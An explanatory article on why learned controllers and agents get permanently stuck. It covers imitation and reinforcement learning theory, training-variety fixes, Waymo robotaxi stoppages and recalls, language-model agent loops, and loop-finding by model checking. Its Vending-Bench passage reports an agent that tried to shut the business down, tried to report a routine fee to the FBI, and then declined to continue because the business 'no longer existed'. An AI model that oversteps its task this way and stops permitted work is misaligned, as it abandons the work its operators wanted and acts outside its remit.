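Chen and colleagues also checked whether idle robots were hesitating between different actions. The variance of the controller's proposed actions was about six times lower when the robot was idle than when it was moving, so the controller was mostly repeating the same ineffective action. This resembles the car at the red light, but pauses in the demonstrations are not always the cause. In a real connector-insertion task, the controller had learned from a simulated expert that never paused, so its training data had no pauses to filter out. Even so, 90% of the failed runs included idling. Chen and colleagues suggest that this idling came from differences between the simulator and the real robot, or from cameras that could not show small but important differences in position.

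## Why does a lack of variety in training make permanent failures more likely?

Training can correct a mistake only if the controller makes it during training. Coverage is how much of the set of states that can occur in use the controller visited in training. When coverage is poor, a permanent failure can arise in four steps:

1. Training adjusts the network's actions in the states it visits, since only those actions affect the reward or the match with the expert.
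2. The network also produces an action in every other state, but that action is a side effect of what it learned elsewhere.
3. Some of these accidental actions lead back to the same input, or round a loop of inputs, so the controller repeats them forever.
4. Training never visits these states, so it never corrects the actions.

### Actions outside the training range

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) show in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* how much these actions depend on chance. For each of three tasks, they took 16 networks that differed only in their random seed and all scored well under training conditions, and then changed the conditions.

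| Task | Change from training | Networks that still did well |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a cart | Much longer track, with the cart at unfamiliar positions | 5 of 16 |
| Mountain car: drive out of a valley to a flag | Flag farther away, car starts by rolling backwards fast | 12 of 16 |
| Aurora: set the sending rate on an internet link | First rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, instead of 0.3 to 1.5 times | 7 of 16 |

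The cart-pole result is surprising because balancing a pole takes the same forces wherever the cart is. But the networks received the cart's position as an input, and training did not determine how they would respond to positions beyond the ends of the short track. The four mountain cars that failed did not reach the flag within 300 steps, so they may have been stuck or just slow.

Amir and colleagues reasoned that good networks give similar outputs while bad ones go wrong in different ways, so they repeatedly discarded the networks that disagreed most with the others. This removed every network that failed in the new conditions, along with some good ones.

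Even a small change in the starting state can make a trained controller perform much worse. In the video game Amidar, the player moves around a grid and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started a trained program with one segment already filled in, which left it slightly less to do. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude. They also distinguish between states a controller visits when it follows its own policy, states it could reach only by acting differently, and states no policy could reach without a change to the environment. An ordinary test covers only the first kind.

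### Short and long outages

In a simulator with only short, well-separated outages, the invented sender never enters its trap, where its last three rates are all 10 with no loss. A network that would hold its rate there and one that would raise it earn the same reward, so training can't favor either. Random exploration might occasionally take the sender there, but probably too rarely to have much effect.

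Now suppose training outages last from 1 to 20 steps, with every length equally likely. Outages of ten steps or more always trap the sender, and those of seven to nine steps sometimes do, so 62.5% of outages trap it. In a 1,000-step episode with one outage at a random time, getting trapped this often would reduce the expected score by about 28%. Raising the rate in that one situation would recover almost all the loss, so training would strongly favor a network that raises it.

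The training outages can be shorter than real ones, because once the sender is at its lowest rate, a 20-step outage leaves it in the same state as a 20,000-step outage. Training only has to put the sender in the trap often enough for the reward to distinguish staying from leaving.

### How imitation errors grow with the length of a run

In imitation learning, the controller's own mistakes can take it into states that aren't in the expert's recordings. Suppose the controller disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in those recordings, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that, over T steps, the controller's expected loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the controller has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar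 states where it goes wrong at every later step.

The bound is much lower if mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of u or less, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the controller itself visits. The table compares mistakes that each lose ten steps with a first mistake that is permanent, using an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

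| Length of run | Steps lost if each mistake costs 10 | Steps lost if the first mistake is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 3,679 (37%) |
| 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | about 90,000 (90%) |

So in the quadratic worst case, the controller never recovers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can ask the expert questions during training.

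Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run if the expert is deterministic, the controller uses one network for every step, that kind of network can represent the expert exactly, and training measures error with the logarithmic loss. Under these conditions, more demonstrations reduce the chance that a run contains any mistake, however long the run is. But the theorem also assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the runs, so it doesn't cover a controller that learns from one-minute recordings and then works for a week.

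Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate because the controller can almost never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that would dampen disturbances if left alone. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, goes from 0.001 to 1 in 73 steps. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the expert's recordings. Any simple controller that imitates the expert well on both will destabilize one of them. More complex controllers can avoid this problem, for instance by planning several actions at a time. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

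The problem also goes away if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations keeps errors from growing exponentially, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the system in the same directions as the controller's later mistakes, so the recordings show how the expert corrects them.

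These theorems measure how far a controller departs from its expert, or how much reward it loses. They explain how a controller can end up in unfamiliar states, but not whether it will get stuck there.

### Repeating a failed action

In reinforcement learning, too little variety in training can produce a controller that never tries a different action. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They trained a program to name the item of clothing in a picture. In each episode, it saw one picture, lost a point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right. They used DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

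On the training pictures, the program learned to guess correctly the first time, so it never needed a second guess. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step because the picture had not changed, which is a liveness failure in the strict sense.

The best strategy is elimination, which means trying the labels in order from most to least likely. A program that can't remember its guesses should choose at random, giving each label a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Suppose one label has a 64% chance of being right and the other has a 36% chance. A program that always chooses the first label gets stuck 36% of the time. The square-root rule takes 1.96 guesses on average, and elimination takes 1.36.

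Adding the same amount of randomness in every situation is not a reliable substitute. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a controller that does this can still perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the controller should be in each situation. A robot should follow the route it has learned in a maze like those in its training, but it may need to explore at random in an unfamiliar one.

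Ghosh and colleagues also trained programs on video game mazes. With only 50 training mazes, the standard algorithm PPO got worse at new mazes as training went on, and ended up scoring below the random policy it had started from. Their own method avoided this decline. It trains four networks on different samples of the levels and combines them so that any action to which one network gives a high probability remains possible. With 200 training levels, it clearly beat PPO on three of four games. These are average scores, so they don't show how many programs got stuck.

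### Why late failures have little effect on training

Most reinforcement learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward k steps away has a weight of 0.99^k, which is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. If an action slowly fills a queue and causes a failure 1,000 steps later, the failure therefore barely lowers the total discounted reward for that action.

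Discounting also makes a permanent failure count for little more than a long one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, losing one unit of reward per step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 100, while losing it for 300 steps comes to about 95. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a discounted version of the quadratic bound for imitation learning that replaces the run's length with 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this is 100 steps, even if the controller will run for years.

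A discount factor closer to 1 gives late failures more weight. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value. But the algorithm then has to estimate sums over thousands of uncertain rewards, which usually makes learning slower and less stable.

The sender doesn't learn to escape its trap because training never reaches it. Discounting doesn't explain this failure, since raising the rate from 10 brings more reward at the very next step. Short episodes also keep training from reaching anything that develops slowly. In their main experiments, Amir and colleagues trained Aurora in episodes of only 50 steps, so it had no experience of what happens at step 5,000. If the algorithm also treats the end of an episode as the end of the task, a controller that gets stuck at step 990 of 1,000 loses at most ten steps of reward.

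### Forgetting how to deal with bad states

A controller's training data can also become less varied as the controller improves. A competent controller rarely enters bad states, so they make up less and less of its recent training data, and its response to them can change without any penalty. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) demonstrated this with a simulated player on a hill. The player earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy needs only one height threshold, moving the player down when it is above the threshold and up when it is below.

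A DQN program quickly learned to avoid falling. As training continued, it switched to always moving up and fell off the edge. It then learned to avoid the edge again, and kept repeating this cycle. On cart-pole, the same algorithm settled into a constant rate of accidents instead of eliminating them.

Sampling accident states more often from the stored training data did not help. Lipton and colleagues had more success with a second network that predicts how likely an accident is within the next few steps. Their method permanently stores the states that came before accidents, and it reduces the main network's reward whenever the predicted risk is high. On the hill, every program trained this way eventually stopped falling. The method was less effective in the game Seaquest, where the reward rose but the accident rate stayed about the same.

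An accident on the hill ends the episode, so this experiment measures repeated failures instead of permanent ones. But the same process could make a controller lose its ability to recover from a stuck state. If a sender learns to avoid low rates, its later training will include fewer of them, and the network could go back to holding its rate at 10. Engineers who stop training at that point would deploy a controller with a trap that an earlier version did not have.

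### Training on mistakes and disturbances

The most direct evidence that more varied training data frees stuck controllers comes from Ross and colleagues' 2010 work on the game Super Mario Bros. They trained a controller to imitate a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The recordings therefore had no examples of Mario standing right next to an obstacle, and the controller often got stuck there. Training on more recordings of the planning program did not help.

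Their method, DAgger, lets the controller play and records what the expert would have done in each state the controller reaches. It adds these actions to the training data, retrains the controller and repeats. In later rounds the controller learned to get past the obstacles. After 20 rounds it traveled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300. It did slightly better if the expert took over some of the time in early rounds, possibly because the data otherwise contained too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. Each attempt lasted at most 60 seconds, and Ross and colleagues did not count how many ended with Mario stuck.

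In another DAgger experiment, on a racing game, extra laps by a human expert didn't improve the controller, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. The game automatically puts a fallen kart back, so this result is about avoiding mistakes rather than escaping a permanent trap.

DAgger needs an expert to say what to do in situations the controller created, which is awkward for a person who isn't in control. Disturbing the expert during the demonstration is easier. *DART* (2017) does this by injecting noise into the expert's actions. In simulated movement tasks, it matched methods that train on the controller's own mistakes, and it did significantly better than ordinary imitation on a real robot. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) describes the benefit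 as adding recovery actions to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in simulation. On a two-legged runner, simple random noise did about as well as DAgger and DART once the noise was large enough. On a humanoid, random noise was more reliable than either. DAgger sometimes did worse because its early controllers performed so badly that they reached unhelpful states. These comparisons measured performance, so they don't show whether noise removes permanent traps. For example, small disturbances while Mario is moving might never leave him standing against a wall, so the training data might not include that situation.

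### Varied starts, varied physics and long runs

Starting episodes in difficult states is another way to improve coverage. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of these states. The method generates pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other, such as the same road with an obstacle removed. If the controller scores lower on the easier version in all of several runs, it must be doing something wrong in the easier state, so the method starts some later training episodes from that state. It repeats the tests throughout training because changes to the network can create new problems.

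They tried this on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The number of bad states fell clearly in two tasks (landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway) and slightly in two others, and the results for the last two were mixed. Training this way produced somewhat fewer high-scoring controllers. On difficult tasks, a controller trained on bad states could quickly forget how to handle normal ones, and when there were only a few bad states, it could overfit to them. Eniser and colleagues counted a state as bad whenever the controller did worse than it could have, so their results don't show how many permanent traps disappeared.

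The starting state also includes the controller's memory, so training can vary that too. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired language models by starting training from memories the models had reached at the end of other texts.

Designers can also randomize a simulator's physics, for example by changing the friction in each episode, so a single network has to work under all of these conditions. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared algorithms on conditions both inside and outside their training range. Standard algorithms generalized better than algorithms designed specifically to generalize. The comparison measured average performance, so it provides little evidence about rare traps.

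Training without resets exposes a controller to the later stages of a long run, but the system can also drift so far that the controller can't learn properly. Pavse and colleagues attribute the growing queues in their experiments to two problems. First, random arrivals hid the effect of each action, so serving an empty queue did not look clearly worse than serving a full one. Second, a network that had learned from queues of ten jobs could not make accurate predictions for queues of 10,000.

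An added reward term gave a penalty whenever the queues grew and a matching bonus whenever they shrank. At the start of training, this raised the estimated disadvantage of serving an empty queue from 0.09 to about 0.25 on a normalized scale. The network also received compressed values of the queue lengths. With both changes, the controllers performed competitively with strong methods that used the system's exact rules. This is evidence about long-run behavior, but a growing queue may still recover.

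A learner can also get stuck during training and collect the same experience over and over. Wan and colleagues' simulated humanoid, for example, stayed in poor positions for a long time when nothing reset it. Mixing long runs with occasional resets seems safer than using either alone.

### What variety cannot fix

Variety in training helps only along the dimensions that the designers vary. If a network trains on outages of every length but always on a link with a capacity of 100, it has no experience of sending at 200. On a link with a capacity of 1,000, its sending rate might climb to about 100 and stay there forever, leaving 90% of the link unused. To prevent this, the designers would have to think of varying the capacity too, and each new dimension multiplies the number of combinations.

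Variety also cannot correct a reward that favors doing nothing. Suppose a car earns one point for each junction it crosses, loses 1,000 points for a collision and collides at 1 junction in 500. It then loses about one point per crossing on average, so it maximizes its reward by stopping at the first junction and staying there. Training in more towns would teach the car to stop in those towns too. Crossing would become worthwhile only if the collision rate fell below about 1 in 1,000 or the designers changed the reward.

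## Do deployed systems and language-model agents get stuck in this way?

Robotaxis sometimes stop in traffic and stay there until someone moves them. In the best-documented case, the evidence mostly suggests that the cars were waiting for a person to answer them, as their designers intended, although the behavior looks like a liveness failure. Software agents built on language models sometimes repeat a useless action until their time or money runs out. These loops are closer to the policy-made traps described earlier, because the agent often has a useful action available and does not choose it.

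A stationary car looks much the same from the sidewalk whatever has stopped it. The possible causes differ in what would free the car:

| Cause | What would free the car |
|---|---|
| Trap made by the learned policy | A different action, which the car could take immediately |
| Programmed wait for human help | An answer from a remote worker |
| Hardware limit, such as a flat battery | Charging, repair or a tow truck |
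| Deadlock among several vehicles | Another vehicle moving first |

Most of the reports concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In its public accounts of these incidents, Waymo does not specify which decisions came from a neural network and which from a hand-written rule, so a learned trap is the hardest of these causes to confirm or rule out.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

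On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a burst of confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an answer came.

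A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, the queue stays short. At 50 a minute, it grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

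The rule "ask, then wait" works only if every request eventually gets an answer, a property Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. Testing one car would not reveal the weakness, because a single request gets a quick reply and the failure appears only when many cars need the same workers at once. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation rules early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now changing them to suit a larger fleet. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure", as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

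Some cars may have gotten stuck because they lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car with no connection cannot receive an answer, even if people are available to give one. Waymo's filing attributes the problem to the volume of requests, and the public documents do not show how many cars lost contact.

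### How many cars were really stuck?

California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area, or about two for each of the 829 cars. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the car in the rest. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, consistent with Waymo's percentage. Its figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled appears to count stops rather than cars.

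Neither number is a count of permanent failures. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by congestion or another stationary vehicle, and that it can't always tell without expert review whether a car needed help. The retrievals include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. But the 96% figure doesn't show that the cars could have recovered alone. Waymo designed them to wait until someone dealt with their requests, so a car that drove on after a remote worker answered might otherwise have kept waiting.

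*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) adds times and consequences from the city's own records. The agency wrote it on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. The table combines the city's information with the times in Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic, and have to spend time moving it |
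| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote workers rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo blocks its route and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car fully blocking a street near a fire; one is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
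| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about Waymo cars and other driverless vehicles reach their peak |

The car at the substation does not fit the backlog explanation well, because it was blocking traffic more than two hours before the requests surged. According to Waymo's filing, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early hours. Fire engines, smoke or a closed road might have stopped this one, but nobody has published the cause.

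SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency believes these records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but it acknowledges that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

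Waymo has not made public how long each car stood still. It reports the durations to the state but claims confidentiality, and its representatives declined to give them at the March hearing. With those durations, an outsider could at least separate two-minute pauses from hour-long blockages. To identify a trap created by the car's policy, one would also need to know whether the car had asked for help, whether it had received an answer, and whether its way was clear. The best-supported explanation for the cars at dark junctions is that they were programmed to wait. The others may have had the inertia problem that affects imitation-trained cars, but there is no public evidence of it.

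Waymo has since introduced an alert that triggers when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. Both measures should shorten the queue, but as Waymo describes them, neither limits how long a car waits if no answer comes.

### When robotaxis block one another

Photographs from the power cut showed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. That may be difficult if the company's system, including its remote workers, treats each car as independent.

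Stationary robotaxis may be deadlocked or just queuing. If cars B and C are queuing behind car A, which is waiting for a remote worker, one answer to A lets all three move. In a deadlock, A cannot move until B does, B cannot move until C does, and C cannot move until A does. All three could wait forever, even though each works properly and is correctly avoiding a collision with the car in front. The deadlock arises from how the three cars interact, so an engineer who tested each car alone would not find it. If one of them had room to reverse, a different policy could end the deadlock.

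About a quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless vehicle. The published descriptions do not show whether any were true deadlocks or all were queues behind one waiting car.

### Flat batteries in July 2026

On the night of July 4, 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks display caused heavy traffic around San Francisco's Presidio park. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that witnesses said cars stood still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them. Those durations come from news reports and social media posts, which are much less reliable than a regulator's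 filing. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

A flat battery is a world-made trap because it is a hardware limit, but a car's earlier choices can lead to it. Suppose a stationary robotaxi uses 3 kilowatts to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and has 9 kilowatt-hours left, enough to wait for three hours. It could drive away after a two-hour jam but would need a tow truck after a four-hour one. A test with jams of up to two hours would never show the problem, just as short outages never trap the invented sender.

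It might therefore have been better to act earlier, by sending cars to charge before the fireworks ended or keeping cars with little charge out of the area. The software or staff that manage the fleet could make either decision, instead of the program driving the car. The public reports do not give the number of flat batteries, how much charge the cars had when they entered the traffic, or whether any stayed still after the road ahead had cleared. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about how Waymos had worsened the traffic.

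### Cars that move when they should stay still

A recall that Waymo filed on November 19, 2026 also involved stopping at junctions, but its cars made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole fleet.

The recall followed a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed a software update on November 6, before it filed the recall. The published accounts don't explain the software error. The car may have relied too much on what it could observe at that moment and responded to a hidden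 officer as if no officer were there. The collision was a safety failure, not a case of a car getting stuck.

The two kinds of failure are connected because a rule that keeps cars from blocking traffic can make them move at the wrong time. The clearest example is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software includes features that stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software sometimes treated the car as an obstruction and drove it past the bus while children might have been getting on or off.

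These features had existed for some time without causing this behavior. It began with a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to decide that a car was obstructing the bus, and the older features then made the car move. So changing one part of a controller can alter what an unchanged part does, and testing either part alone could miss this.

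Waymo knew of no collisions from this behavior but linked 12 citations to it. Between November 5 and 17, 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

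Waymo has dealt with another safety problem by giving up some usefulness. Its second recall of November 19 concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. There were eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. This prevents further incidents of this kind but also means the cars can't complete freeway trips.

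### Viral reports of single cars

A TikTok video posted on May 20, 2026, shows a woman stuck behind two Waymos that stay still at a green light. She waited for 50 minutes and called the police, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*. If the account is accurate, the incident resembles the inertia problem. But the cars could equally have been waiting for a remote worker, or the car in front could have had a fault and blocked the one behind. The 91-second video doesn't show the whole wait or what the software was doing.

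Another video, from August 2026, appears to show a Tesla robotaxi in Austin driving into a corner closed off by bollards, stopping for several seconds, and then hitting two of them as it forces its way out. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* relies on a Reddit post and cites no confirmation from Tesla or a regulator. The school bus recall is much stronger evidence that software that keeps a car moving can make it less safe.

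### Why language-model agents repeat themselves

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the model receives a transcript of its instructions, earlier actions and their results, then writes the next action. The transcript acts as a history window that grows as the agent works.

Suppose an agent keeps trying to open a file that does not exist. After five attempts, its transcript contains five copies of the same command, each followed by the same error message. Pipis and colleagues found that a language model becomes more likely to repeat a passage the more often the text has already repeated it. Each failed attempt can therefore make another one more likely, even though the error message should make it less likely.

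Randomness does not guarantee that an agent will escape a loop if its chance of escaping keeps falling. The table gives three invented patterns for an agent that has just begun to loop.

| Chance of escaping at each successive step | Still looping after 99 steps | Loops forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 every time | About 4 in 10 trillion | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 1% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 50.5% | 50% |

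In the last pattern, the agent can escape at every step, but its chance of escaping shrinks so quickly that half of these loops never end. The probability of remaining in the loop is the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ..., which approaches one half.

A model can take in only so much text, so some agent software deletes the oldest entries when the transcript gets too long. The remaining entries form a fixed window like the sender's. If one repeated exchange fills that window, and the error messages contain no clock or counter, the model can receive exactly the same input again. A model that always picks its most probable action will then loop until something outside changes. Other software replaces old entries with a summary. A summary that records 40 failed attempts to open the file might help the model try something else, but one that records only the plan to open it could start the loop again.

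### A vending machine business that never recovers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents by having them run a simulated vending machine. The agent must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Each decision is simple, so the test mainly measures whether the agent keeps behaving sensibly over a long run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, two of the stronger models at the time, made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, lost track of orders, or went off on long digressions and rarely recovered. In one run, the agent treated its stock as delivered before it had arrived. It later tried to close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied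 that the business no longer existed.

This was a policy-made trap at first, because the agent could have gone back to selling drinks and snacks. It can later become a world-made trap if the agent runs out of money. An agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so it could do nothing for 250 days and still cover the fee. After that, it couldn't buy stock, so even a sensible new decision might be too late to help.

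Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when these breakdowns happened and when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in) filled up. Running out of room therefore does not seem to be the main cause. The agents rarely recovered, but because the runs were finite, they don't prove that an agent would never have recovered. The models are also several generations old, so their failure rates should not be applied to current agents.

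### When a fresh start helps

An agent stuck with one transcript may work normally with another. If repeated text in the transcript keeps the agent looping, starting the same model with a new transcript removes the cause. Wiping the maze controller's memory helped for a similar reason. The loop may still be permanent within the original run, but the operator can restore the agent without retraining the model or repairing its environment.

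A new transcript does not undo what the agent has already done. If it has deleted a file it needs or spent all its money, the next attempt starts with the same problem. The model may also make the same mistake again because the task itself leads it there. An engineer can separate these possibilities by saving the state of the files, accounts and other surroundings when an agent gets stuck, then running several copies from that point:

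- If copies with a new transcript recover and copies with the old one do not, the old transcript was keeping the agent stuck.
- If copies recover only when the surroundings are also restored, the agent had damaged something it needed.
- If copies fail even with a new transcript and restored surroundings, but a different model succeeds, the original model's policy is the likely cause.

A benchmark that automatically retries failed tasks can hide loops that end when the agent starts a new transcript, just as resets hide a robot's traps. Such retries may be reasonable in a benchmark if the agent's operator will also retry its tasks. But an agent that works alone for weeks gets no retry unless its software can detect the loop and restart the agent.

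## How can stuck states be found without waiting for them?

An engineer who runs the invented sender until it gets stuck will wait about 28 hours on average. A computer can instead search for states that lead back to themselves. The search can start from any state, so it doesn't have to wait for the rare event that would normally take the controller into a stuck state.

### How bounded model checking finds a loop

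Bounded model checking is an exhaustive search for a run of at most k states that violates a requirement. Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues express a liveness violation as a formula:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁…ₖ₋₁ T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁…ₖ ¬G(xᵢ) ∧ ⋁ᵢ₌₁…ₖ₋₁ (xₖ = xᵢ)

A sequence of states satisfies this formula if:

- x₁ is an allowed starting state (I);
- each state is a possible successor of the one before it (T);
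- none of the states is good (G);
- the last state equals an earlier one.

A stuck run has entered a loop that contains no good state. A deterministic controller will stay in that loop as long as the environment keeps responding the same way.

A tiny thermostat network shows how a computer can solve the formula. Suppose it is 25°F outside, and at each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When the room is at x degrees, the network adds this much heat:

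max(0, x − 40) − 1.4 × max(0, x − 50).

In normal use, this keeps the room at 65°F, where the network adds four degrees per step and the room loses four. To find a stuck state with k = 2, the computer needs a temperature below 65°F at which heating and heat loss are equal. Each max term is either zero or positive, so it can check the combinations separately:

- If both terms are zero, there is no heating, and the balance is at 25°F.
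- If only the first is positive, x − 40 = 0.1(x − 25), so the balance is at about 41.7°F.
- If both are positive, the balance is at 65°F, which is a good state and doesn't count.

The search therefore finds two stuck states. In the first, at 25°F, the room is as cold as the air outside and the heating stays off. The second, at 41.7°F, is a tipping point, since a slightly warmer room would heat up to 65°F and a slightly colder one would cool to 25°F. A real room would not stay at 41.7°F for long, but both states satisfy the formula.

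Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Kazak's and Eliyahu's teams used the program Marabou, which can often rule out many combinations at once, although its running time still grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

For longer runs, the program joins k copies of the network into one. The first copy receives x₁, the second x₂, and so on. Extra constraints link each input to the previous input and action, and require the last input to equal an earlier one. The program then either finds k inputs that meet the constraints or proves that none exist. Aurora, a network that controls sending rates, has 48 neurons, so eight copies have 384, and the worst-case number of combinations rises from 2⁴⁸ to 2³⁸⁴.

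The choice of starting states also affects how long a path the search needs. For the invented sender, a state counts as good if the rule raises the rate there. A search that must start in the normal cycle needs a path of 12 states to find the trap, because the rate must first fall from 90 to 10 and stay there until the last loss has left the window. If the search can start anywhere, two states are enough, because a window of 10, 10 and 10 is followed by itself. However, that search might also return a window of 50, 50 and 50, which normal operation never produces.

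### Results for congestion control and video streaming

Kazak and colleagues built a tool called Verily and used it on the congestion controller Custard. Eliyahu and colleagues built its successor, whiRL, and tested Aurora and a video streaming controller called Pensieve. The table lists their liveness results.

| Controller | Possible failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Custard | Holds a constant rate on an underused link | None found with k = 2 |
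| Aurora | Holds its rate under excellent conditions | None found up to k = 10 |
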